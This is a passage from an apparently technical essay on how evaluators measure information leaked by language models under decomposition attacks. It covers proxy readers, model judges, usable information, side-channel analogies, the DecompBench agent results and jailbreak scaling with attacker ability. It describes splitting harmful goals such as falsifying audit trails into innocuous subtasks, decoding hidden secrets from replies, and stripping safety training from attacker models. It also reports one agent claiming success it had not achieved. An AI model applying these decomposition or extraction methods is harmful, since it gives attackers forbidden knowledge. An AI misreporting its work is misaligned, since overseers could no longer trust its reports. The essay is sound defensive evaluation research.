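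Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect larger models to leak more. They compare a real victim with an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. When each answers *k* sub-questions, the probabilities that their answers combine into something forbidden differ by at most √(*k*Δ/2), where Δ is the victim's average excess loss per answer, a measure in nats of how far its answers depart from the ideal model's. Larger models usually have lower loss, so this limit tightens as they grow. But probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with five sub-questions the limit is informative only when Δ is under 0.4 nats for a whole answer. For a 50-token answer, that is 0.008 nats per token, an extremely close match. The evidence that larger models leak more therefore comes mostly from the comparisons.

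Pairwise comparison shows which victim's answers help more, but not whether they help enough to matter. Suppose two guests are trying to reach a party in Lisbon, and one plans to fly to Porto and the other to Rio. A judge would prefer the first plan, but neither guest would reach the party. A victim can likewise win every comparison even if its answers are of no real use, or lose every one even if they are dangerous. A tester could add a baseline text that the proxy writes without any victim's answers. A victim that could not beat this text would have leaked nothing that the judges could detect.

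Liao and colleagues also scored each text separately, but most scores were at or near the maximum. A refusal scored 0, and any other text scored between 0 and 1 according to how convincing and specific it was. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98 and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85. Every judge gave the maximum score to more than two-thirds of the texts. The judges probably rewarded any text that looked complete, since neither rating measures whether the text is correct, though the tiny model's answers may really have been nearly as useful as GPT-5.2's. The proxy may also have filled gaps from its own knowledge despite its instructions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated either of their evaluations against human judgement.

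### When judges cannot tell correct from plausible

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested model judges on harmless material where the right verdict was known. The judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation worked if changing the facts it named would get the request allowed, which the researchers could check exactly. Asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished the explanations that worked from those that didn't. In pairs with one of each, judges rated the working explanation higher 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

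The judges did better when asked directly whether changing those facts would get the request allowed. Two of them ranked the working explanation higher 97% and 92% of the time, but the third did so only 67% of the time. Liao and colleagues asked their judges about practical help, which is closer to this direct question. But they had no exact check on the harmful plans, so we can't know whether their judges performed more like the first two or the third.

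Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so that ten of them provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. With the same average correlation between errors, four judges would provide about as much as 2.5 independent ones. Judges also have biases that voting may not remove. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two texts was reversed. A tester can run every comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

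Liao and colleagues examine disagreement between judges most closely for Qwen3-32B against GPT-5.2. At least three of the four judges agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 goals, or 81%, but four judges tossing coins would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time. All four agreed on only 123 goals, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.066, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can also be low when one side nearly always wins, because chance agreement is then high. That explains the value of 0.146 for Qwen3-0.6B against Qwen3-32B, where all four judges agreed on 75% of goals, but not the 0.066, which reflects real disagreement about which victim helped more.

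A tester who has a reference answer doesn't need judges. The tester can multiply the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. Liao and colleagues tried this with 100 harmless how-to instructions. They broke each into separate facts, trained small models on data that included only the facts, and found that wider models gave the withheld instructions a higher probability. This score is close to the belief-based one, but it depends on the reference answer's wording, so a proxy that had worked out the same instructions but would phrase them differently could score low.

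### Whether the harmful result comes about

The tester can also ignore the text and check what has changed in the world. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) does this with DecompBench, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that can use tools. The agents work in a simulated office with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. Each of the 253 tasks has a harmful goal, such as falsifying an audit trail, and another model splits the task into an average of six subtasks. The agent does these one at a time, and the researchers clear the conversation after each, so only the changes to the office carry over.

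An attack can succeed without a reader putting the answers together, just as a baker, a florist and a caterer can bring about a surprise party even if each knows only about their own order. When the attack ends, the researchers run a set of checks, such as whether a certain row is in the database, and count the attack as successful only if every check passes. About 75% of the checks use only fixed rules. The rest involve a model judge, for example to decide whether a forged document is believable. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150.

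The table shows the results as percentages of tasks. The last column covers tasks that the agent attempted in parts, without refusing, but did not complete.

| Agent | Success, whole task | Success, in subtasks | Refused, whole task | Refused, in subtasks | Failed without refusing, in subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 68.3 | 88.3 | 5.7 | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 25.7 |
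| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 48.2 | 93.7 | 16.6 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7 | 32.0 | 23.9 | 1.8 | 66.1 |

Checking the office catches failures that a judge reading the agent's reports could miss. In one case, an agent misread a reply and used the wrong value in every later step. It reported success throughout, but the checks found none of the required changes.

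But an agent can have a low success rate without being safe. Claude Opus 5 completed far fewer attacks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but refusals account for only about 8 points of the 25-point gap. The rest comes from failed attempts, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A later version that made fewer mistakes could complete many more attacks with the same safeguards.

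Kothamasu and colleagues also report the share of individual checks passed, which gives credit for partial progress. A model that refuses every task may still score above zero on this measure. Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the tasks but passed 13.7% of the checks, too many to come from the few tasks it didn't refuse. It may have done some work before refusing, or some checks may pass without any work being done. Running the checks on an untouched office would show which.

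As a baseline, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model altered so that it does not refuse. It refused none and completed none, so the tasks are too hard for a weak model to do in one go. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they did not give their weak model the subtasks, so some of the agents' success may come from the work being easier in small pieces. DecompBench also can't measure how much an attacker learned, because the agent makes the changes itself and the attacker could finish the task knowing no more than at the start.

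## What the score estimates

A belief-based leakage score measures how much a transcript changed one particular model's beliefs. Testers usually want to know how much the victim's answers revealed, which may be more or less than the score suggests. A short calculation shows where this difference comes from for the average log ratio, log(p_after / p_before) averaged over many questions. The calculation requires a measure of how much information a text contains, and the standard measure assumes a reader far more capable than any attacker.

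### Information that a reader can use

The standard measure comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s. The mutual information between a transcript and an answer is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that remains, on average, after someone has read the transcript:

mutual information = H(answer) − H(answer | transcript)

In the party example, the host's three answers carry the full 2 bits about the city, because they leave no uncertainty.

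This definition assumes an ideal reader who has unlimited computing power and draws every conclusion the text allows. That assumption can give odd results. In an example from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), a spy intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though no one else could understand them.

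Decrypting an opponent's messages would not increase their mutual information with the opponent's plans, because no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with anything else. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. Yet a spy with the decrypted messages can predict the opponent's next move far better than a spy with the encrypted ones.

Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information, which is what a restricted class of readers can extract. The class, written V, might contain all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain design. Each reader in the class assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and H_V is the lowest average surprise at the right answer that any of them achieves:

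usable information = H_V(answer) − H_V(answer | transcript)

If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only readers who cannot break the cipher, the encrypted messages carry almost no usable information about the plans. Decrypting the messages adds no new facts, but it creates usable information by putting the existing facts in a form these readers can use.

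The definition has one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some reader in the class could arrive at a set of probabilities, the class must also include a reader who gives those probabilities regardless of the text. The best reader can therefore ignore an unhelpful text, so usable information is never negative.

The same transcript can therefore leak different amounts to different readers. Suppose the host gives the flight time in Finnish. A guest who reads Finnish still gets 2 bits from the three answers, but one who doesn't can only narrow the answer to Lisbon or Rio, so she gets 1 bit. A guest who understands every word but knows no geography gets 0 bits.

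Usable information suits leakage tests better than mutual information because the answers to many forbidden questions are already published. Someone who had read and understood everything published would gain nothing from the victim's replies to such questions, so the mutual information would be zero. A real attacker could still gain a great deal from a clear explanation.

The way a tester questions the proxy also affects what it can extract. A model can extract less when it must give its answer letter immediately than when it can first write out its reasoning. The difference could be large for a transcript whose clues take several steps to combine.

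### Information beyond a baseline

A leakage test aims to measure what the transcript adds to the proxy's own knowledge. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended usable information to cover this kind of problem. The paper studied probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb.

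A probe can often guess the property it is trained to predict from the word alone, so researchers usually train one probe on the model's internal activity and another on the word as a baseline, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues instead give one probe the word alone and the other both the word and the internal activity. The difference between these scores shows how much the activity improves the prediction beyond the word alone.

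The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a guest knows that people in the party's city speak Portuguese, and the host tells her only that the flight takes under three hours. Her prior knowledge is worth 1 bit, because it cuts four cities to two. The flight time by itself rules out only Rio, so it is worth 0.42 bits. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −0.58 bits. But the guest can combine the flight time with what she knew and conclude that the party is in Lisbon, so the host's answer was worth 1 bit to her.

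Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in ELMo, an early language model with two layers that use a word's context. With the usual method, the first of these layers carried 0.20 bits about parts of speech beyond the baseline and the second carried 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers halved. In a larger model, RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers under the usual method. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself had faded.

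A leakage test already follows the conditional pattern, because the proxy still has its own knowledge when it reads the transcript. The log ratio is also the usual way to estimate usable information. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for each item in a dataset and takes the average. In one collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the tweets carried 0.649 bits of usable information about the labels, and a list of offensive words by itself accounted for 0.563 bits, or about 87% of the total.

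Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to predict the label from the tweet and another to predict it from a blank input. The training pushed each copy towards the best predictions its type of model could make. Even then, their estimates could be slightly above or below zero when there was no information to find, so they ignored anything under 0.01 bits. Glukhov and colleagues instead used ready-made models as proxies, without training them for either attempt. Such a proxy may be far from the best predictor of its type, and its mistakes affect the estimate.

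### How the proxy's mistakes change the estimate

Suppose the host throws a party every month and picks one of the four cities at random each time. Before each party, a guest gives a probability for every city, reads the host's answers and gives her probabilities again. As before, p_before and p_after are the probabilities she gives the right city. Let t_before and t_after be the true probabilities of that city. In this example, t_before is always 0.25, and t_after is always 1 because the host's answers settle the matter. For any one party:

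log₂(p_after / p_before) = log₂(t_after / t_before) − log₂(t_after / p_after) + log₂(t_before / p_before)

The true probabilities cancel out on the right-hand side, so the equation holds whatever they are. The average of log₂(t_after / t_before) over many parties is the mutual information between the host's answers and the city. The other two terms compare the guest's probabilities with the true ones, and their averages are Kullback-Leibler divergences.

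A Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much a person's probabilities *p* differ from the true probabilities *t*. To calculate it, take *t* × log₂(*t*/*p*) for each possible answer and add up the results. The total is the extra surprise that the person can expect, on average, because her probabilities are wrong. It is zero if they exactly match the true ones and positive otherwise. The equation for the average is therefore:

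estimate = mutual information − error after reading + error before reading

A guest who misunderstands the host's answers makes a large error after reading them, which lowers the estimate. A guest who starts with badly wrong beliefs makes a large error before reading, which raises the estimate because she has more room to improve. The table shows the errors and estimates, in bits, for four guests who read the same answers, which always leak 2 bits.

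| Probabilities before reading | Probability of the right city after reading | Error before | Error after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each city | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 on each city | 0.70 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| 0.85 on Rio, 0.05 on each of the others | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.51 | 2.79 |
| 0.25 on each city | 0.97 half the time, 0.01 half the time | 0 | 3.34 | −1.34 |

The estimate is 2.79 bits for the guest who always starts by giving Rio a probability of 0.85, although 2 bits are enough to identify one of four equally likely cities. When the party is in Rio, her log ratio is −0.28 because she becomes less sure of the right answer. When it is in any other city, her log ratio is 3.81. Three-quarters of the parties are in other cities, so these large gains pull the average above 2 bits.

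If the target attacker has the same mistaken belief about Rio, 2.79 bits fairly describes how much that attacker's predictions improve. But a language model's starting probabilities often reflect quirks that no human attacker would share, such as a preference for the letter A or the overconfidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in tuned models. Part of the estimate then comes from the choice of proxy.

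A proxy's initial error can make the estimate positive even when nothing has leaked. Suppose the host's answers are useless, but rethinking the question makes the guest drop her fixation on Rio and assign each city a probability of 0.25. The mutual information and her final error are both zero, so the estimate equals her initial error of 1.30 bits. A tester could detect this by giving the proxy transcripts from other questions, as with the random noise discussed earlier. A milder initial bias, such as a probability of 0.40 on A and 0.20 on each other letter, would add only 0.07 bits.

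The equation shows that a proxy's gain is a safe minimum for what a better reader would have learned from the same transcript only if the proxy's error before reading is no larger than its error after. The two errors can also cancel. If the guest had started with 0.65 on Rio and divided the rest evenly, then ended with 0.70 on the right city, the estimate would have been 1.97 bits, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck.

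The equation does not apply to Glukhov and colleagues' score, because they multiply each log ratio by p_after before averaging. The useless transcript described earlier moved the proxy's probabilities at random. In that case, the reading error lowers the average log ratio, as the equation predicts, but raises the weighted score.

The equation also needs a population of questions whose answers vary. If the tester considers only one party, and it is in Lisbon, the true probability of Lisbon is 1 both before and after the guest reads anything. The mutual information is then zero, and the whole log ratio in the equation comes from changes in the guest's errors. With a party every month, the city varies and the host's answers can carry information about it.

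This is a problem for benchmarks such as WMDP, where every question has one fixed answer. A tester can create some variation by shuffling the options, so that each letter is right a quarter of the time. But a proxy that knows some biology will favour the right letter more often than chance, and the tester would have to include that knowledge in the true starting probabilities, which nobody knows. The tester can still calculate an average log ratio, but cannot tell how much of it is information from the victim and how much comes from the proxy's errors.

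### An older measure from cryptography

Engineers who test the security of computer chips dealt with imperfect attackers long before anyone tested language models for leakage. The power a chip draws while encrypting data depends slightly on the data, so an attacker who measures the power can sometimes work out the secret key. This is called a side-channel attack. The attacker needs a statistical model that links the measurements to the key, and often builds it by studying a similar chip. This model plays the same role as the proxy, since a poor one extracts less information than the measurements contain.

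Renauld, Standaert and colleagues (2011), in *A Formal Study of Power Variability Issues and Side-Channel Attacks*, studied this problem with 20 chips made to the same design. The chips varied enough that a model built from one could fail on another. To measure how much an attacker would get from an imperfect model, they introduced perceived information:

perceived information = H(secret) − the model's average surprise at the true secret

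Perceived information is never higher than the mutual information, and it is negative if the model misinterprets the measurements badly enough. It is negative for the guest in the last row of the table. The host's answers settle the question, but the guest misreads them so confidently that she would have done better to ignore them. Renauld and colleagues also found that less noise in the measurements could lower the perceived information, because a model that misinterprets a clean signal assigns more probability to the wrong value. Clearer answers from a victim could similarly lower the score of a proxy that misinterprets them.

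Building the model from several chips helped avoid negative values, but it also made the model less accurate for any one chip. Perceived information is still used, and *Perceived Information Revisited II* describes it as a major measure for side-channel attacks that use deep learning.

Perceived information differs from the average log ratio in its starting point. The engineer uses the true entropy of the secret, so the model's initial beliefs do not matter and only its reading error is left:

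perceived information = mutual information − error after reading

*Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (Masure, Cassiers and colleagues, 2023) calls this reading error the regret. It credits Bronchain and colleagues (2019) with showing that perceived information cannot exceed the mutual information, whatever the model, and that the two are equal only if the model exactly matches the true probabilities. If a tester scored guests this way, the two who end with 0.70 on the right city would both get 1.49 bits, including the one who starts fixated on Rio.

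This guarantee requires the tester to know how likely each secret was before the attack. That is easy for an encryption key, which the engineer can choose at random, and for the random numbers in the study by Fairoze and colleagues. Subtracting a decoder's cross-entropy from the 3.32 bits in each digit gives its perceived information, provided the decoder has not seen the test replies during training. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) also uses lower bounds to estimate how many bits of mutual information a language model leaks with each query, but gets them by training a separate network.

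If the facts are published, a tester who assumed that all four options started out equally likely, instead of measuring a baseline, would count anything the proxy had already learned in training as leakage.

Security engineers also want an upper limit on how much a better attacker might extract. Bronchain and colleagues obtained one by treating their measurements as the true distribution. This overestimates the information on average, because it counts accidental patterns in the data as real. The overestimate shrinks as the engineer collects more data, but Masure and colleagues showed that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of readings in each measurement. If each reading can take 16 values, a measurement with four readings needs about 4,096 times as much data as a measurement with one.

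This limit would be useless for transcripts because almost every transcript is unique. A tester who treated the collected transcripts as the whole population could look up the answer that goes with each one, so the upper limit for a four-option question would always be 2 bits, even if the transcripts contained nothing relevant.

Masure and colleagues propose a more practical limit, which is how much information the best model of a given type could extract from the measurements, rather than how much the measurements contain. They call this the learnable information. When the entropy of the secret is known, it equals the usable information for that type of model. A trained model's score on new data cannot exceed the learnable information. Its score on its own training data is, on average, at least as high as the learnable information, provided the training found the best possible fit to that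 data. The gap between the two scores shows how much the engineer could still gain by collecting more data.

A leakage tester could do the same by training a proxy on transcripts with known answers, then testing it on those transcripts and on new ones. This would again require secrets with known starting probabilities, as well as many transcripts. The upper limit would apply only to proxies of that type.

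A model of the wrong type can miss information however much data it has. *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* (Durvaux, Standaert and Merino Del Pozo, 2016) distinguishes estimation errors, which come from too little data, from assumption errors, which arise because the model cannot represent the true pattern. Estimation errors are fairly easy to detect, because the model's results vary when the engineer trains and tests it on different parts of the data. Assumption errors are harder to find because the true pattern is unknown. In simulations by Masure and colleagues, models that assumed a simple bell curve recovered nearly all the information when the measurements were very noisy. With less noise, the true pattern no longer resembled a bell curve, and the models missed more of the information even with a great deal of data.

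You can't detect this kind of error from a model's own confidence. Durvaux and colleagues discuss hypothetical information, the amount a model would extract from an imaginary chip that behaved exactly as the model predicts. Even a completely wrong model gets a positive score. A leakage tester would make the same mistake by measuring the drop in the proxy's entropy without checking its answers. The guest who misheard the host and became nearly certain of Rio would appear to have gained 1.76 bits.

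## When the proxy is a weaker reader than the attacker

The proxy may do no better on the forbidden question after reading the transcript. A tester can take this as evidence that the victim leaked little only if a useful transcript would have helped the proxy. A stronger attacker may still learn something from the transcript, just as a guest who speaks Finnish can understand a flight time given in Finnish when other guests can't.

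The tester therefore learns more from a gain than from a failure. If the proxy gains, and controls rule out other explanations, at least one reader can use the victim's answers, and a better reader probably can too. If the proxy gains nothing, that result applies only to this proxy and these sub-questions.

### Why a proxy can miss information

The proxy may have missed a leak because it sent the wrong requests. Fairoze and colleagues sent 18 kinds of harmless request to models that were protecting a two-digit number. Requests for lists or grids of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended requests, such as one for a recipe, leaked nothing that the decoders could detect. A tester who had sent only open-ended requests would have judged every model safe. But the decoders may also have been too weak to detect a leak. When the researchers used 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot,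 simple decoders recovered a one-digit secret more often than chance from all six models tested. The secrets were shorter and the requests were different, so the two results don't conflict, but they show how hard it is to tell whether a model leaks nothing or the decoder is missing the leak.

The proxy may also have discarded the information during extraction, when it keeps only what looks relevant. Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from Claude Opus 4.6's replies, so that no reply could contain the secret. A decoder using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) still identified the right digit 61% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A proxy that noted only the relevant parts of those replies would have written nothing down. A tester can check for this loss by giving the proxy the full replies and seeing whether its score rises.

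Even when the proxy has every fact it needs, it may fail to combine them, or may change its probabilities too little, as the models that Imran and colleagues tested did. Giving the same transcript to another model distinguishes this problem from poor sub-questions. If the second model gains a good deal from the transcript, it contained information that the proxy failed to use.

A safety-trained proxy may refuse to act as an attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models before using them as attackers, because safety-trained models typically refuse that role (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025). A proxy rarely refuses when it only has to pick a letter, but it may still decline to write sub-questions or take notes. If the tester counts those refusals as failed attempts, the victim will look safer than it is.

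A proxy that makes too few queries can miss a leak made up of many weak clues. Suppose each of the host's replies is 1.2 times as likely if the party is in Lisbon as if it is in any of the other three cities. The guest starts with odds of 1 to 3 on Lisbon, and each independent reply multiplies those odds by 1.2. After six replies, the most that Glukhov and colleagues' proxies could get, her probability for Lisbon rises from 0.25 to 0.50. After 20 replies it is 0.93, and after 50 it is above 0.999.

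*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that a weaker model inferred hidden information from a stronger model's answers to harmless queries. It succeeded up to 80% of the time against models that handle both images and text, and its success rose consistently with the number of queries. Repeating a question helps only if the victim's wording varies. Glukhov and colleagues used greedy decoding, so repeating a question would have given their proxy the same reply every time.

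### A small reader that beat a large one

A lack of training is easy to overlook, because an untrained proxy may otherwise be an excellent model. Fairoze and colleagues measured its effect most clearly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one user and asked it for routine writing, such as an email explaining a change in the user's productivity. A reader then had to determine, from the writing alone, whether Claude had received each fact.

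One reader was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters that the researchers trained on Claude's outputs. The other was DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general-purpose model that they used as a judge without further training. The true-positive rate is the share of facts given to Claude that the reader detected, and the false-positive rate is the share of facts not given to Claude that the reader wrongly reported. Advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so random guessing gives 0.

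| Reader | True positives | False positives | Advantage | True positives when false positives are 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 | 8.2% |

The trained reader's advantage is more than five times the judge's, but the trained reader also had a much lower threshold for answering yes. When the researchers made it as strict as the judge, it found 1.7 times as many facts as the judge did and still missed about six out of seven.

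Even at the looser setting, the trained reader did better than guesswork would. If the judge had also said yes to a random 30% of the cases it had rejected, it would have made as many false reports as the trained reader but found only 36% of the facts instead of 64%. The judge picked up strong clues about a few facts, and the trained reader also picked up weak clues about many others. In one email, both readers detected that the user had taken four days off work to attend court, which the email mentioned. Only the trained reader detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email did not mention.

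A tester therefore can't use size alone to judge how well a proxy reads. But the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from training, because the two readers also had different instructions. The researchers told the judge, DeepSeek-R1, to look for explicit repetition, and it might have done better if asked to guess from any clue. They also tested only one user and one victim model, so the trained reader may have learned how that user's facts affect Claude's emails.

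The secrets also differ from those in most leakage tests. They were private facts in Claude's context, and they affected its writing partly through style. The researchers could run Claude with and without each fact to get labelled examples for training. A tester cannot add or remove a single piece of chemistry knowledge inside a victim model in the same way. A reader can also detect from a reply's style that the victim knows something without learning what it knows. An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge needs the content, which may be spread over many answers.

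A proxy may recover little because the victim leaks little or because the proxy cannot read the leak, and a further experiment shows how easily the two can be confused. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on Claude's replies under one confidentiality instruction, then used it on replies under four others. It identified 64% of digits when the instruction was a long formal policy but only 5% when it was a single casual line. They concluded that Claude leaks less under the casual instruction. Their separate evidence was that Claude avoided writing the secret number under the stricter wording but not under the casual one. But the decoder had never seen replies written under the casual instruction. Retraining it on some would show whether the leak had gone or had only changed form.

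### How success changes with the attacker's ability

Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks rather than leakage, and measured how much an attacker's general ability matters. They ran four attack methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and victim models and measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score.

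For any one victim, success depended on the gap between the two models. If *a* is the attacker's share of right answers on the test and *v* is the victim's, the gap is:

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*v* / (1 − *v*))

The median relationship between this gap and the success rate *s*, leaving out a few unusually robust early Llama models, was:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Against a victim that scores 0.80 on the test, an attacker that scores 0.62, about the best in the study, should succeed on 9% of requests. An attacker that scores 0.898, the study's assumed score for a human, should succeed on 64%. A tester with only the weaker attacker would think this victim fairly safe.

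These numbers don't apply to leakage tests. Panfilov and colleagues counted forbidden outputs, so a proxy that pieced together an answer from harmless replies would have scored zero. Success also correlated more strongly with attackers' scores in the social sciences than with their scores in science and engineering, perhaps because a jailbreak depends on persuasion. Reading a technical transcript probably depends more on knowledge of the subject.

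Stronger victims were harder to jailbreak, but Liao and colleagues found that larger victims tended to give more useful answers to harmless sub-questions. A weak proxy could therefore gain more from a stronger victim by asking it such questions.

General ability is also an incomplete measure of an attacker's strength. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that special training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker without changing its test score. The small reader that outdid DeepSeek-R1 suggests the same is true of reading.

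### What training on the victim's answers adds

In an ordinary leakage test, the proxy reads the transcript, answers the question and starts afresh on the next one. An attacker can instead train a model on thousands of the victim's answers, and the model keeps what it learns. Kaunismaa and colleagues used this attack to close about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Training the open model on textbooks or on its own answers helped little or made it worse, so the gain came from the frontier model's answers.

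The gain depended heavily on the subject of the training data. Training on harmless answers from the field closest to the forbidden tasks closed 34% of the gap, while training on answers about biology closed 17%. More data helped on some tasks, but on others the improvement stopped early. The smallest open model, Llama 3.1 8B, closed 25% of its gap, compared with 39% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The two models started from different levels, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Glukhov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as one of their proxies, so a larger attacker might have got more out of the same victims.

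Training may also work better when the reader is related to the victim. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, in which a model trained on another model's number sequences picked up that model's traits, such as a preference for owls, as long as both came from the same base model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect, but found it was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral.

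If training an unrelated proxy produces no gain, a tester can't assume that a model related to the victim would also learn nothing. This caution applies even though a fondness for owls is not a forbidden fact, and Fairoze and colleagues' decoders could read Claude's answers without being related to Claude.

### Better readers and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use the strongest available model as the reader. The strongest models are often commercial, so they may refuse the task, and using them means sending a possibly sensitive transcript to another company. They are also the most likely to be able to give the forbidden answer without the transcript.

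Testing several readers and reporting the best result is often more informative than testing one, because no single reader is best for every victim. The table shows how often four simple decoders identified the one-digit secret in Fairoze and colleagues' test with real people's requests. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Victim | Digit counts | Reply length | Writing style | Sentence embeddings |
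|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3% | 53.8% | 33.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 57.5% | 38.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

A tester who used only sentence embeddings would conclude that Claude leaked a great deal and GPT-5.4 leaked nothing, but one who used only reply length would find that both leaked.

Picking the best of several results biases the score upward, because some useless readers will do well by luck. On this test of 80 cases, the best of ten readers who were only guessing would typically score about 15%. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing a reader on one set of questions and scoring it on another. Fairoze and colleagues also retrained their decoders with the secrets shuffled, and none of the 42 scores was significantly above chance.

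The tester must also choose one proxy for the whole test. If a question with four options counted as solved whenever any of three proxies got it right, three proxies guessing at random would score 58%.

Taking the highest score across proxies is even riskier with the average log ratio, because a proxy may score highest by starting with the least accurate prior rather than by extracting the most information from the transcript.

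Training the reader requires examples with known answers, but perhaps not many. On the models that leaked most, Fairoze and colleagues' decoders stopped improving after about 200 to 400 training secrets. On GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, their two-digit decoders never beat chance, however much data they had. When a learning curve is flat, more data of the same kind probably won't help that type of decoder, but another type might still do better. A tester can also train the model that writes the sub-questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* reports a larger measured gain after doing this.

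A decoder trained on one model can still be useful against another. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder for Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted about 1.7 bits of a two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6's replies, compared with 2.4 bits for Claude's own decoder. An attacker who doesn't know which model wrote the answers therefore still has some chance of decoding them.

A larger budget helps only if the proxy uses it well. For four-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues tried a method that chose each request based on the digits it had already guessed. It recovered 82% of the secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 but only 23% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 44% from each model with fixed requests. The method also used 20 times as many training queries and a larger decoder, so its success on Claude may not be due to the choice of requests alone. Its training queries would have cost about $5,000 for Claude, compared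 with $250 for the fixed requests. Reporting the proxy's gain at several budgets would show whether the gain was still rising when the tester stopped.

All these remedies can uncover leakage that a weaker test missed, but they don't set an upper limit on the leakage, because there may always be a better reader that nobody has tried.

### How soon an estimate expires

An attacker can store the victim's answers and have a better model read them later. A leakage estimate should therefore include its date and the names of the models that read the transcript.

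Progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, gives a rough idea of how long an estimate will last. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its combined capability index. The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

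The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The longer figure may better indicate how well these models would read an unfamiliar transcript, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. It may also be somewhat too high, since some services that run open models for private tests may degrade their performance.

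Suppose a tester uses the best open-weight model as the proxy in January. If these lags hold, attackers will be able to download a model as good as January's best closed one sometime between May and November. They may soon be able to run one at home too, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. But these lags all describe gaps that open models have already closed, and the present gap could last longer.

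Estimates also go out of date when the victim model changes. When Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with those of the newer Claude 4 Opus, the same open model closed 71% of the original gap instead of 39%. They recommend that defenders reassess this risk frequently.

A better reader doesn't always make an old transcript more dangerous. If the forbidden answer is in the published literature, a later model may know it unaided, so the transcript adds nothing. But later models are unlikely to learn a private fact about a user in training, so the old replies may remain an attacker's only source, and later models will infer the fact from them more easily.

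### Whether a strong proxy misrepresents a novice

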